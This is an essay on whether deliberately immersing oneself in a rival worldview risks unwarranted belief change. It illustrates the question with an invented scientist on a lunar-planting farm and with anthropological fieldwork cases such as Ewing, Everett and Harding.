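# Immersion in a rival worldview and the risk of unwarranted belief change

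## What immersion is and when a change of belief is unwarranted

Immersion means deliberately living, practising, speaking or reasoning within a worldview for a time in order to understand it. Anthropologists do it in fieldwork, undercover agents do it in their investigations, and people who cannot understand their opponents are often advised to try it. Someone who enters a worldview to study it may come to believe part of it, more because of friendship or habit than because of evidence or argument. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how large this risk is and whether it is a reason to avoid immersion.

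In an invented case, a soil scientist named Marta regards planting by the moon as superstition. She wants to know why intelligent farmers do it, so she spends six months on a cooperative farm where everyone sows, weeds and harvests by a lunar calendar. She follows the calendar herself and eats with the farmers every evening. By the fourth month she is explaining the method to visitors on open days, because the farmers are busy and she is good at it. By the time she goes home, she is half convinced that planting by the moon works.

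Marta entered a worldview, a connected set of beliefs, concepts and standards of evidence through which a group interprets events. Her farmers believe that the moon draws water through soil and sap. They have a concept she lacked, the "closed" day, on which nothing should be sown. They also trust a grower's forty years of watching a field more than any trial on small plots. The parts support one another. When a crop sown on the right day fails, the farmers conclude that somebody handled the seed badly and keep trusting the calendar.

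"Half convinced" can be stated as a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, although everyday speech treats belief as something a person either has or lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who believes more strongly that Vienna is the capital of Austria than that it has more inhabitants than Budapest. Marta's credence that lunar sowing raises yields was about 0.02 when she arrived and about 0.5 when she left. Had it risen only to 0.1, she would have thought the idea five times as probable as before but still told anyone who asked that she rejected it, so counting only outright converts would miss the change.

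### Three forms of immersion

Marta did three things on the farm, each of which could have changed her beliefs in a different way. Many people do only one of them.

She practised the worldview by carrying out the actions it prescribes. She looked up the moon's phase before opening a seed packet and wrote it beside each sowing in a notebook. After some weeks she was seeing matches between the moon's phase and her crops that she would never have looked for before, and people remember such matches more easily than the cases that don't fit.

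She also lived among believers. The farmers became her companions, so she had more to lose by voicing a doubt at supper in the fifth month than in the first. Schwenkler's *Risking Belief* describes a starker case, in which a secret agent infiltrates an extremist group whose ideology she rejects and has to allow for the chance that close contact will soften her opposition.

On open days Marta argued for the calendar as though she believed in it. To prepare, she collected reasons in its favour and answers to the usual objections. The role didn't require her to look for new ones. Competitive debaters also argue for positions they may not hold. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to a side of a topical motion. Gamba (2025) designed an experiment that is closer to Marta's open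 days. It randomly assigns some participants to defend the view opposite to their own, in writing or in live debate, and gives all of them an incentive to appear sincere.

Fieldwork tends to mix the forms of immersion. *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (Luhrmann, 1989) describes people in London who practised ritual magic. Luhrmann made friends among them, met them on equal terms and was initiated into several of their covens. Many were educated, middle-class people who had begun as sceptics, and she wanted to explain how they had become committed. When the forms mix like this, it is hard to tell afterwards which of them caused any change of belief. Evidence about debaters may apply poorly to people who share a house with believers, and vice versa.

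### What makes a change of belief unwarranted

A change of belief is unwarranted when whatever produced it would have moved the person about as much had the new belief been false. Whether Marta's change was warranted therefore depends on what produced it. Her friends at home think she has made a mistake, because the moon does nothing for crops, while her friends on the farm think she has finally noticed something obvious. Both groups judge the change only by the belief she ended up with.

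Most of what happened to Marta fails this test. The farmers would have been just as good company if the moon had no effect on plants, and she would have given the same talk as many times. The farmers also chose which fields to show her, and nearly every farm has a few good ones, so even the fine crops she saw are weak evidence.

Suppose that she had instead divided a field into plots, sown half of them on days chosen by the lunar calendar and half on days chosen at random, and weighed the harvest. A well-designed trial might show a clear difference four times in five if the moon matters, and one time in twenty by chance if it doesn't. Because the result depends, though imperfectly, on whether the moon matters, a clear difference would give her good reason to become more confident that it does.

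Learning, then, is changing one's mind because of evidence or arguments that bear on whether the belief is true, while recruitment is changing it because of belonging, habit, status or repetition. Recruitment can happen without anyone intending it, as with the farmers, who were glad of the help and had no plan to convert anyone. Schwenkler similarly distinguishes learning from what he calls "mere persuasion" or control. He thinks propaganda and emotional manipulation are objectionable ways of acquiring beliefs even when the beliefs are true.

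A belief is not faulty just because something caused it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and also justifies it, since parents seldom call a girl Owen. In the debating competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards whichever side they had drawn. The draw was a very different sort of cause, because it took no account of which side was right. If it pushes two debaters towards opposite answers, they cannot both be getting closer to the facts.

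The influence of company is harder to classify than that of a random draw, because other people's beliefs can be evidence. If forty farmers had each kept honest records and independently concluded that the calendar works, Marta would have a serious reason to reconsider. But if all forty got the idea from the same founder and repeat it at supper, their agreement is little more evidence than the founder's word alone. Marta may well have been learning from the same people who were recruiting her, so her 0.5 may partly reflect what she learned and partly their recruiting.

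The test concerns what caused a belief, so a true belief sometimes fails it and a false one sometimes passes. For example, a young man might join a running club, want its members' good opinion, and pick up from them the true belief that cigarettes cause lung cancer. He would have picked up the opposite belief just as readily from friends who laughed at health warnings. He was recruited to a true belief because he happened to have the right friends, not because he learned anything about cigarettes.

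A warranted change of belief can also make the belief less accurate. If the moon has no effect and Marta's plot trial had been the one in twenty that shows an effect by chance, she would have raised her credence for a good reason and ended further from the truth. Schwenkler would not call this learning, because he reserves the word for coming to know something. A wider sense that includes such cases is more useful to someone who is immersed, because she can examine her reasons but has no independent way to check the answer.

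The size of a change in belief does not determine whether it is warranted. Seeing a birth certificate can justify raising a credence from near 0 to near 1. A much smaller rise, from 0.02 to 0.05, may be unwarranted because it results only from repetition.

### Where a belief came from and what moved it

Philosophers discuss much of this under the heading of irrelevant influences. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines these as influences that have affected a person's belief but do not bear on whether the belief is true. Vavova adds that not all of them are bad. Upbringing, schooling and chance have affected nearly everything anyone believes, and if that alone made a belief irrational, hardly any beliefs would be rational.

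Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction (between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is), while Harvard students tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

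*Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) gives a shorter example. Fred's parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood. Fred realises that if they had chosen the conservative one, he would have reached quite different political views on essentially the same evidence.

A belief can be warranted even if chance played a part in how the person came to hold it. A refinement from Schechter, in a reply to Elga, helps to show why. He counts a factor as irrelevant only if it bears neither on the truth of the claim nor on the person's having evidence for it. Suppose Marta chose this particular farm because a cousin there had a spare room. The room has nothing to do with the moon, but if she ran a good plot trial on the farm, the room is part of the reason she has the evidence, and this doesn't make her new credence any less warranted. Her reason for being on the farm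 is separate from what changed her credence once she was there. Fred's and Cohen's beliefs are harder to defend, because in both stories the evidence would have been much the same either way, so something other than the evidence made the difference.

Whether Fred should become less confident on discovering this is also disputed, and Elga resists the quick answer that he should. But someone with real grounds for suspecting a belief cannot use that same belief to dismiss the suspicion. Vavova imagines an experiment in which volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer finds the evidence that they do overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. She then learns by email that the video shown to half the volunteers contained subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that the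 experimenters cannot say which half she was in. She may not reason that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she was therefore lucky enough to escape the cues. Marta would be making the same mistake if she reasoned that the calendar works and that she was fortunate to meet people who could show her.

### Staying unmoved

Suppose a colleague, Joost, spends the same six months on the same farm, sees a well-run trial come out in favour of the calendar, and goes home with his credence still at 0.02. If he would have stayed at 0.02 whatever the trial had shown, because people at his institute would laugh at anything else, then his steadiness has as little to do with the truth as Marta's drift. Simion, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, classes resistance to easily available evidence as a malfunction in its own right. Schwenkler's caricature of it is the religious dogmatist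 who rejects every scientific claim that conflicts with her faith, simply because it does.

The caricature has some basis in psychology. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses work on "cultural cognition", which suggests that people assess the evidence on politically charged scientific questions, such as global warming, in ways that fit their existing political beliefs. Marta's institute is a community too, with its own social ties. Her original 0.02 may have been well founded, but she cannot assume so just because she held it first.

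A further difficulty is that any worldview includes standards of evidence. If immersion changes these, it changes how a person would check whether she had learned anything. This is Paul's central worry in *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021). Her example is a religious sceptic who declines to join in worship because he fears coming to accept as evidence things he does not count as evidence now. He does not fear evidence that would persuade him as he is. Marta arrived trusting plot trials. If she left trusting the grower's experienced eye, her half-conviction might look like recruitment when judged by her old standard and like learning when judged by her new one.

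### Four positions on entering a rival worldview

People who have thought about cases like Marta's give four kinds of advice. Some say to enter fully, because only someone who shares the farmers' beliefs, at least for a while, can understand what the farmers mean by them. Others say to enter without believing and to set aside whether the calendar works. They would regard Marta's half-conviction as a lapse of the sort that anthropologists used to call going native. A third group says to stay out when one knows a view to be false. Jeremy Fantl goes further, holding that one should rarely engage with its advocates even with a closed mind, a claim that McCormick (2024) disputes in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*. A fourth group says to choose conversion knowingly, as Blaise Pascal urged unbelievers to do when he told them to act as if they believed.

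The disagreement is partly philosophical. It concerns whether understanding a worldview requires believing it, and whether people can rationally choose an experience that they foresee will change their minds in a way they would now reject. The rest of the disagreement is about how much practice and company actually change people's beliefs. If they have only a slight effect, Marta could have entered the farm as deeply as she liked with little risk. If they have a large effect, much depends on whether someone in her position can notice the change as it happens.

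## Why some hold that a worldview can be understood only from inside

The case for entering a worldview fully starts from a demand most people would accept, which John Stuart Mill made in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that, and that people should hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them. He thought it was not enough to learn these arguments from one's own teachers, who supply the refutations along with them. A teacher who thinks an argument is wrong tends to leave out whatever makes it attractive, often without noticing, and the pupil learns to rebut a version that nobody holds.

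Mill also complained that most educated people, including fluent debaters, had never "thrown themselves into the mental position of those who think differently", but his remedy was still argument. Where an important truth has no living opponents, he wanted people to invent some and give them the best case a devil's advocate could devise, so he evidently thought a person could make a case without believing it. His advice gives Marta a reason to go to the farm and hear the growers out, but not to sow by the moon herself.

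### Kuhn on translating and going native

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn supplied a reason to think that listening to a rival view, without immersion in it, falls short. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) describes scientists as working within a paradigm, a shared framework of theory, methods and standards, until a revolution replaces it with another. Each side in a revolution uses its own paradigm to argue for that paradigm. Such arguments can show what research would be like for those who accepted the new view, but they cannot compel people who "refuse to step into the circle".

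In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn explained why the two sides also misunderstand each other. Scientists learn a word such as "planet" largely from examples, and a revolution changes which things are grouped together. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while his followers did the reverse. The two sides can therefore use the same word differently without realising it, and they have no neutral vocabulary in which to state both theories.

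Kuhn's remedy was translation. Each side treats the other as speakers of a foreign language, finds the words that cause trouble, and tries to work out what the others would see and say in a given situation. If they don't dismiss each other's strange remarks as error or madness, they may in time become very good at predicting each other. Marta translates when she tells a colleague that a closed day is one on which the farmers expect seed to fail.

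Kuhn held that translating a worldview does not make it one's own. For that, a person must go native and find that he is thinking in the new language instead of translating out of it. Marta would have gone native if she noticed that Thursday was closed and put the seed back in the shed without thinking about what the farmers believed. Kuhn added that nobody can deliberately choose whether to make this transition. At some point the learner finds that he has "slipped into the new language without a decision having been made".

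This is probably the best argument for full immersion, but it also shows the hazard. If complete understanding means thinking in the language, someone who only translates it understands the worldview incompletely. But someone who goes further to gain that understanding cannot be sure of stopping before she also acquires the beliefs. Practice in a language makes a person fluent whether or not the theory expressed in it is true, so a change of belief that came from fluency alone would be unwarranted.

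Kuhn thought that scientists have reasons for changing paradigms. In his account, good reasons motivate conversion and make it more likely, but they are not the same thing as conversion. He described physicists who met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age and found the arguments fully persuasive, but never felt at home in the new theory and used it as foreigners. If people can be persuaded of a theory without coming to think in its terms, they can presumably also come to think in its terms without being persuaded, and this possibility should worry Marta.

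The scientists Kuhn described shared most of their language with their opponents, and both sides wanted a theory that solved puzzles about nature. Anthropologists often have much less in common with the people they study, but Tresch (2001), in *On going native*, still draws a fieldwork method for them from Kuhn.

### Ewing's dream of a saint

The anthropologist Katherine Ewing faced the choice between translating and believing during fieldwork among Sufis (Muslim mystics) in Pakistan. *Beyond Belief* (Howard, 2013) quotes at length from her account in *Dreams from a Saint* (Ewing, 1994). Early in her stay, a Sufi saint promised to come to her while she slept. That night she dreamt that a white horse approached her, felt something touch her thumb, and woke so abruptly that she sat upright. A young woman on the next cot, who had been critical of the saint when they visited him together, said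 at once that he had come as promised. Ewing remarked aloud on the power of suggestion, but the feeling of the touch continued to haunt her.

Pakistanis who had studied abroad told her that their saints had helped them in examinations. For years she classed such stories as "magical thinking" and treated them as information about how Pakistanis conceive of the self. Then she mentioned the dream in passing to a Pakistani psychiatrist, who was keenly interested. He had much the same theoretical training as she did and still thought that saints could visit people, which contradicted her assumption that modern education wears such beliefs away.

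Ewing concluded that anthropologists' professed neutrality covers a refusal to believe, which they cannot hide from the people they live with. She also thought that by refusing to believe, they insist on Western terms for the whole relationship. Fieldworkers often report a gulf between how they and their hosts interpret events. In a passage that Howard quotes, Ewing attributes most of this gulf to the taboo against going native.

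She is right that refusing in advance is a bias. A researcher who has decided that nothing could count as a visit from a saint is in the same position as Joost, whose mind no field trial could have changed. But a researcher can think such a visit unlikely without ruling it out. Ewing had just heard a holy man say that he would come to her in her sleep, and that promise could easily have produced a dream whether or not saints can enter dreams. The dream was therefore weak evidence of a visit, and suggestion was a sensible explanation. If the saint had told a third person beforehand that he would appear as a white horse and touch her thumb, suggestion would have explained much less. A sceptic who can name such a result, and would change her mind if she got it, has not refused in advance.

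It is unclear how much Ewing's own beliefs changed. Howard writes that Ewing realised many years later that the saint had come to her, but also describes her as still wavering between Freud and the Sufis after a second saint and a second dream.

### Insight from having one's own view shaken

Some anthropologists go further and hold that the shock itself produces the insight. Willerslev and Suhr (2018), in *Is there a place for faith in anthropology?*, object to "methodological atheism", the professional rule that researchers should not take apparently absurd religious experiences at face value, and propose "methodological faith" instead. By faith they mean something close to the opposite of certainty. They take the idea from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, for whom faith meant continuing to trust without an explanation.

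Willerslev and Suhr both draw on their own fieldwork. Willerslev was starving in a Siberian log cabin with a young hunter named Ivan when he dreamt of a woman and a swaddled child. In the dream he drank the woman's milk and ate her flesh. After waking he went out, shot a cow moose and her calf, and drank the milk that ran from the cow's udder. He pressed Ivan to explain the resemblance, and Ivan told him to let go of proof, since there was none. Suhr helped hold down a man named Feisal during an exorcism in Denmark, reciting a Qur'anic prayer for his own protection while secular explanations ran through his head. Feisal did not know whether spirits or his own mind had caused his condition.

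Willerslev and Suhr infer from cases like these that the fear of going native is misplaced, because the people anthropologists study are often as uncertain as their visitors. This view separates Willerslev and Suhr from Edith Turner, the best-known defender of going native. At a healing ritual in Zambia in 1985, Turner saw a grey sphere about six inches across come out of a patient's back, and she concluded that spirits exist. Willerslev and Suhr think that flatly asserting that spirits exist is not very different from flatly denying it, since both assume that the human intellect can settle the matter.

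They therefore ask a fieldworker only to doubt her own view, not to adopt someone else's. But their examples give limited support to the idea that shock produces understanding. A starving man is likely to dream of food, so the dream is little evidence of whether animals offer themselves to hunters. The dream mattered because it gave Willerslev a reason to keep asking, but he learned from Ivan's answer that Ivan lived with the spirits without claiming to explain them.

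Willerslev and Suhr also rely on a selection of cases. In a reply, Jacob Copeman and John Hagström point to fieldworkers who took part in rituals and felt nothing. One, Ruy Blanes, attended Pentecostal churches in Lisbon and Madrid, where members told him that he had to be touched by God, but he never was. Willerslev and Suhr answered that encounters like his seem to have been profoundly unsettling too. If both feeling the divine and failing to feel it support the thesis, it is hard to see what could count against it. A fairer test would also include cases where a shock taught the fieldworker nothing and cases where insight came without a shock.

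### The missionary who lost his faith

Daniel Everett's story is more useful to defenders of immersion, because he lost the strong beliefs he went in with. He went to the Brazilian Amazon in 1977 as a missionary and linguist, to learn the language of the Pirahã, a people of a few hundred, and translate the Bible into it. In *Don't Sleep, There Are Snakes* (2008) he recalls that they asked him what Jesus looked like, and lost interest when they learned that neither he nor anyone he knew had seen Jesus. They also seemed content, although his training had led him to expect people who needed saving. By the mid-1980s he no longer believed in God. He hid this from his family for more than a decade, and his marriage ended after he told them.

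A defender can reasonably call this learning. Everett could not answer the objection that he was passing on claims without good testimony, and he also saw an expectation fail. His social ties gave him strong reason to stay a Christian, since his wife, employer and church were all Christian. He also did not simply absorb what his hosts believed. His book opens with a crowd of Pirahã watching a spirit on a beach across the river, where he and his daughter could see only sand.

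Other facts count against that reading. The Pirahã would have dismissed the Gospels just as quickly if the Gospels were true, because no first-century event has living witnesses. Their indifference was therefore not evidence about Jesus, although the question behind it may have been a good one. Their contentment was evidence against what Everett had expected of people without Christianity, but much weaker evidence about whether God exists. He was also studying linguistics at a Brazilian university from 1978, so secular colleagues may have influenced him as much as the Pirahã did. His wife, Keren, lived in the same villages and remained a missionary.

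The view that Everett changed his beliefs because he learned something would be doubtful if he had demanded eyewitnesses for the resurrection but not for other ancient events he still believed in, because then the standard of evidence would not have changed his mind. It would also be weaker if notes from the time showed that his doubts grew with his affection for the Pirahã and that he found the arguments afterwards. A memoir written more than twenty years later cannot settle either point.

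### From taking part to being open to belief

All these writers make it plausible that understanding a worldview takes some participation, if only in conversation. Defenders of full immersion usually add that participation works only for someone who is open to believing. To support full immersion, "open" has to mean that Marta seriously considers adopting the farmers' interpretation of events before she has evidence for it. If it means only that evidence could change her mind, she was already open when she arrived, as is any careful sceptic.

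There are good reasons to doubt that understanding requires this. Kuhn's model translators are historians of science, who learn to describe the world as a discarded theory presents it. A historian can explain why eighteenth-century chemists thought that all metals contain phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, and can predict what they would have said about a new experiment, without being tempted to believe in it. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard let the oracles of the Azande, in central Africa, guide his conduct while he lived among them, but he wrote that witches as the Azande conceive them "clearly cannot exist". His study of them became a classic. Setting aside the question of truth in this way is called bracketing.

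Emma Cohen, an anthropologist who explains spirit possession through cognitive science, spent eighteen months with a possession religion in Belém, Brazil. Howard criticises her for leaving no room for real spirits. Yet the practitioners let Cohen, despite her unbelief, stand beside a patient and hold the bowl while a possessed healer spat out what she later heard were thirteen catfish bones. Howard fairly complains that she never investigated where the bones came from, but a curious sceptic would also have wanted to know.

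Defenders can reply that such people understand what believers say and do but not what it is like to believe. The Sufis whom Ewing studied held that true understanding cannot be separated from first-hand experience and true belief. They could say that Blanes felt nothing in the churches because he had gone in unwilling to go native, so he is a poor counterexample to their view. But Copeman and Hagström's reply describes members of a Sufi order in Macedonia who believed and tried hard, yet still could not feel what their rituals were meant to make them feel. They asked one another why they were so inept. Either these men understood Sufism without the experience, or their belief was not enough for understanding it.

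Believing in a worldview can even make it harder to understand. A fieldworker who had become as certain of spirits as Turner was would probably have misread Ivan, who lived by his dreams but did not claim to know why they came true.

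## Why others hold that one can enter a worldview without believing it

Many anthropologists think that a person can participate fully in a worldview while setting aside whether it is true, roughly as Evans-Pritchard did among the Azande. Anthropologists had practical reasons to want such a method. Their fieldwork involves living for a year or more among people whose beliefs they seldom share, and they have long worried that some fieldworkers will abandon their role as researchers.

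### The worry about going native

"Going native" was a colonial expression before it became a term in research methods. Europeans in the colonies used it, usually with contempt, for compatriots who wore local dress, married locally or came to prefer local ways. *Going Native*, an encyclopedia article, describes a more sentimental North American version, in which white members of fraternal orders, campers and revolutionaries "played Indian". They acted out an invented Indian who stood for a simpler life, and learned little about actual native people from it.

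Anthropologists ran less risk of adopting the beliefs they studied while they stayed at home. James Frazer, one of the discipline's Victorian founders, sent book-length questionnaires to missionaries and colonial officials, who called local experts to their verandahs and read out the questions. According to the London Review of Books' *Off the Verandah*, Frazer was horrified at the idea when someone asked whether he had ever met any savages. Frank Hamilton Cushing had already spent years among the Zuñi of New Mexico, who initiated him into a priesthood, but he was an exception. Bronislaw Malinowski's expeditions to Papua during the First World War did much to make it normal for anthropologists to live with the people they studied. Textbooks then had to advise students on how involved to become, and they usually recommended moderate involvement.

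In a short 1952 paper, the sociologist S. M. Miller named one form of the danger "over-rapport". He was studying the leaders of a local trade union and got on well with them, and they told him delicate things about how the union worked. He then found that he could not question their basic attitudes closely without antagonising them, so he dropped some lines of inquiry.

This could have happened even if Miller had adopted none of the union leaders' opinions. Marta, too, could have rejected everything the farmers said about the moon and still not asked to see the cooperative's yield records, because she had to eat with them that evening. Setting aside the question of truth would not have helped her, since friendship had affected what she was willing to ask rather than what she believed.

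Anthropologists also feared for their objectivity. Dullo (2021), in *On two modalities of our secularity*, quotes the anthropologist Meyer Fortes, who wrote that theologians must believe but that anthropologists "cannot but be agnostic if they want to achieve objectivity". Even if a convert were right, her colleagues would find it harder to tell whether she was describing a religion or defending it, and her career might suffer whatever the quality of her work. Dullo notes that Ewing, the anthropologist who dreamt of the saint, saw going native as a professional risk as well as a personal one.

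### Atheism, agnosticism and play as methods

In *Negotiating Blurred Boundaries*, the anthropologist Fiona Bowie (2016) recalls a séance in a darkened room in Oxfordshire, where she held her neighbours' hands and sang along to a cassette. The medium sat in a "cabinet", gagged, blindfolded and tied to a chair. Bowie reports that for two hours the sitters heard voices that claimed to belong to the dead, that glowing trumpets flew around the room, and that the medium's cardigan ended up back to front. Anthropologists have proposed several ways to study such an event without first deciding whether the dead were there.

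In the late 1960s, the sociologist Peter Berger proposed methodological atheism, which requires a researcher to treat all religious ideas and institutions as human creations. Bialecki (2014) explains in *Does God Exist in Methodological Atheism?* that this keeps any god out of the explanation but leaves open whether the ideas refer to one, and Berger himself was a Lutheran. At the séance, a researcher following his rule would attribute nothing to a spirit and would ask instead whom the sitters had lost, who had trained the medium, and how singing in the dark prepares people to hear voices.

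Bialecki, who describes himself as in effect an atheist, regards this as the default in the anthropology of religion and thinks it makes researchers overlook things. His example is Omri Elisha's book about evangelicals in the American South who started charitable projects because they felt God compelled them. Bialecki admires the book but finds almost nothing in it about how these people believed God acted on them. The omission is real, but Berger's rule did not require it. A researcher can describe in detail how someone learns to recognise God's voice while still treating the learning as a human activity. Berger later retreated from the rule, arguing that secular social science is only one social formation among others.

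Ninian Smart, a Scottish scholar of religion, thought Berger's rule was not neutral enough, because a researcher who has to explain every god as a human product has in practice already assumed that gods are nothing more. In 1973 Smart proposed methodological agnosticism, under which the researcher neither affirms nor denies that the gods exist. He distinguished what is real to believers from what exists. A researcher at the séance could report that a dead uncle was real to his niece, who wept and took his advice, without saying whether he had survived death.

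Bowie calls methodological agnosticism the most popular approach to spirit possession and mediumship, but also "a kind of mental gymnastics". She objects that researchers must at some point say openly whether they think something is real. If they keep the question open indefinitely, nothing they see or hear can unsettle the view they started with.

Her objection is sound, but it does not favour spirits. Darkness and a hidden medium are just what a fraud would arrange, and an infrared camera might have shown somebody carrying the trumpets. Bracketing makes a strict agnostic less likely to be recruited, but it also leaves her no reason to ask for the camera, so she misses evidence of fraud along with any evidence of an afterlife.

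Dullo instead questions whether agnostics are as neutral as they suppose. In an older approach, which he calls "extinction", the anthropologist knows that there are no witches and looks for the family or political quarrel behind an accusation. In a newer approach, "captivity", researchers don't judge whether the accusation is true and explain how witches become real to the people concerned. In both approaches, researchers accept only human actions as explanations. An agnostic and an atheist may therefore write much the same account.

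In the 1990s the Dutch anthropologist André Droogers proposed methodological ludism, from the Latin word for play. He defined play as the capacity to deal with two or more ways of classifying reality at once, treating each as if it were true. Chess players, for example, care about a king while knowing that it is a piece of wood. A ludist at the séance would talk to the dead uncle as though he were present and notice what that was like. She would also think about grief and suggestion as though they explained everything. Unlike Smart's agnostic, who stays outside both accounts, she tries to work from inside each in turn.

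This probably gives her a better idea of what the sitters experience, but it also exposes her to more risk. Chess players know they are both playing, and the game ends. The niece at the séance is not playing, and neither were Marta's farmers. Had Marta observed the closed days in Droogers's spirit, she would have spent six months among people who observed them in earnest, with nobody to remind her that she had meant it as a game.

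### Accepting a theory without believing it

Berger, Smart and Droogers told researchers how to work, but a person can follow their advice and still be wrong about what she believes. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a more exact account of how someone might use a theory constantly without believing it. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. On his account, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A physicist who accepts the theory of electrons uses it to explain new results and design experiments, but she need not believe that electrons exist.

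Van Fraassen thought that a scientist who accepts a theory could be completely immersed in its picture of the world and still suspend judgment on what it implies about unobservable things. In the laboratory she says that an electron hit the screen, without adding a silent reservation. She talks about her beliefs only when someone asks, and then answers that the theory implies electrons exist and that she accepts the theory.

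Her position is at least consistent. Let T be the claim that the whole theory is true and E the claim that it is empirically adequate. T entails E, but E could be true while T is false, so T can't be more probable than E. She might have a credence of 0.95 in E and 0.4 in T. She would then rely on the theory for every prediction while doubting its account of what lies behind the observations.

Van Fraassen's idea helps Marta less than it seems to. The farmers hold that the moon draws water through the sap, which nobody on the farm can see, and that seed sown on the right day yields more, which anyone can check by weighing the harvest. To accept the calendar in van Fraassen's sense, Marta would have to believe the claim about yields, which is the claim she doubted. Acceptance without belief is more useful when the dispute is about something unobservable. But even religious worldviews often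 make claims about observable things, such as that a saint helps students in examinations.

Marta needs something weaker, which van Fraassen also allowed for. A person can speak within a theory without accepting it at all, as Kuhn's historians do when they explain what a chemist would have expected phlogiston to do.

The philosopher Paul Horwich objected in 1991 that acceptance, as van Fraassen describes it, cannot be told apart from belief. He noted that certain kinds of observation produce a belief in electrons, and that the belief leads someone to make certain predictions, inferences and statements and to plan accordingly. If that is what believing amounts to, a physicist who does all this believes in electrons, and she is wrong about her own state of mind when she says that she only accepts the theory.

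A defender of van Fraassen can reply that acceptance and belief lead people to respond differently in some situations. Suppose a rival theory made the same predictions without positing electrons and was easier to calculate with. Someone who merely accepted the electron theory could switch without feeling that she had given up a truth, while a believer would think the new theory convenient but false. People also use theories they know are false. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge with Newton's mechanics, although relativity has replaced it, and they would not use it for a particle moving at nearly the speed of light.

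Horwich objects to the idea that someone could use a theory without restriction and still not believe it, and the engineers do not refute that objection. But they suggest a way to test someone's claim to be bracketing. If Marta consults the calendar only on the farm, she can plausibly say she is following a local custom. If she also consults it before sowing beans in her own garden, with nobody watching and no research to do, her claim to have an open mind is less convincing. Even then, her credence need not be high, since looking up the moon takes her no effort.

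Evans-Pritchard admitted that among the Azande he too used to react to misfortunes in terms of witchcraft, and that he often had to make an effort to stop. On Horwich's view, this reaction is part of believing in witchcraft. But Evans-Pritchard noticed the reaction and corrected it, which someone who simply believed in witches would have had no reason to do.

### Harding at the stop sign

The anthropologist Susan Harding went to Lynchburg, Virginia, to study the fundamentalist Baptists around the preacher Jerry Falwell. She later admitted in *Convicted by the Holy Spirit* that she had thought she could "participate in the culture I was observing without partaking of it". Early in her fieldwork, she went to interview a pastor, Milton Cantrell. He never mentioned her research, and within minutes he had turned the interview into an attempt to save her that lasted an hour and a half.

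Cantrell mostly told her stories. He said God had called him to preach while he was under a car changing the oil, and that God had talked then while he listened, just as he was now talking while she listened. He asked what would happen if she died that day, and told her about a man he had recently buried, who had choked on food. Finally, he left her speechless by telling her that he had accidentally killed his fourteen-year-old son while operating a crane, and that God had given him peace when he accepted the death.

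Harding was driving back to her motel at dusk when she pulled out from a stop sign and another car nearly hit her. She braked, sat stunned, and asked herself, "What is God trying to tell me?" She recognised her own voice using Cantrell's language.

Harding did not become a born-again Christian, but she concluded that the "membrane" between disbelief and belief is much thinner than people think, and that she had begun to cross it just by trying to understand him. His talk was so intense that she had no attention left to put it into her own words as he spoke. She had also chosen to listen uncritically, to grasp what he meant from his point of view.

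The thought gave her no evidence about God. Cantrell had just spent part of the afternoon warning her that death can come at any moment, so a near-collision would probably have brought his words to mind whether or not God existed. If the episode raised her credence, the increase was unwarranted, but it is less clear that her credence rose at all. Harding describes such a state as "unconscious belief", in which a person begins to interpret events and act as a believer would. But one sentence in a moment of fright may show only that she had learned how these Baptists talk about accidents. Nothing in her account suggests that she changed her plans because of it.

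Her experience is therefore better evidence that bracketing is incomplete than that it fails. She could decide what to assert, but not which interpretation came to her first. An occasional thought like this is probably harmless if the person notices it, as she did at once. If such interpretations came every day and stopped seeming foreign, they would amount to what Luhrmann calls interpretive drift.

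### Other fieldworkers who crossed the line or stood on it

Bennetta Jules-Rosette studied and joined the Apostles of John Maranke, an independent African church. Harding quotes from *The Conversion Experience* (1975), where Jules-Rosette describes conversion as "a powerful clash" that comes with a shift between realms of thought and action, in which the terms of physical existence seem to change. She continued to publish scholarly analysis of the church, so joining did not end her work as a researcher, though the textbooks' warnings might suggest it would.

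She is not an example of successful bracketing, though, since someone who joins a church has usually stopped setting aside whether its teaching is true. The shock she describes is poor evidence for that teaching, because people report similar upheavals on entering religions that contradict one another. She would probably have felt it whether or not the Apostles were right. But she may have had other reasons for converting, so this does not show that her conversion was unwarranted.

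Some fieldworkers found that the people they studied would not let them be neutral. When Harding told the Baptists that she was gathering material for a book, they took this as God's way of leading her to him. In their eyes she was either saved or lost. Jeanne Favret-Saada had even less room to stay neutral when she studied witchcraft in the Bocage, a farming region of north-western France. According to Bowie, farmers there denied knowing anything about witchcraft when asked directly. Favret-Saada concluded that only the bewitched and those who lifted spells took part in talk about witchcraft, and that an outsider who was neither would never hear it.

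Bowie reports something similar from Cameroon, where she could not have gained access to a mission community, or understood it, without associating with its members for a long time and sharing their religious life. Taking part did not require belief in either place. The Bocage farmers needed to be confident that Favret-Saada would not ridicule them, and she could give them that confidence without being certain that anyone had cast a spell.

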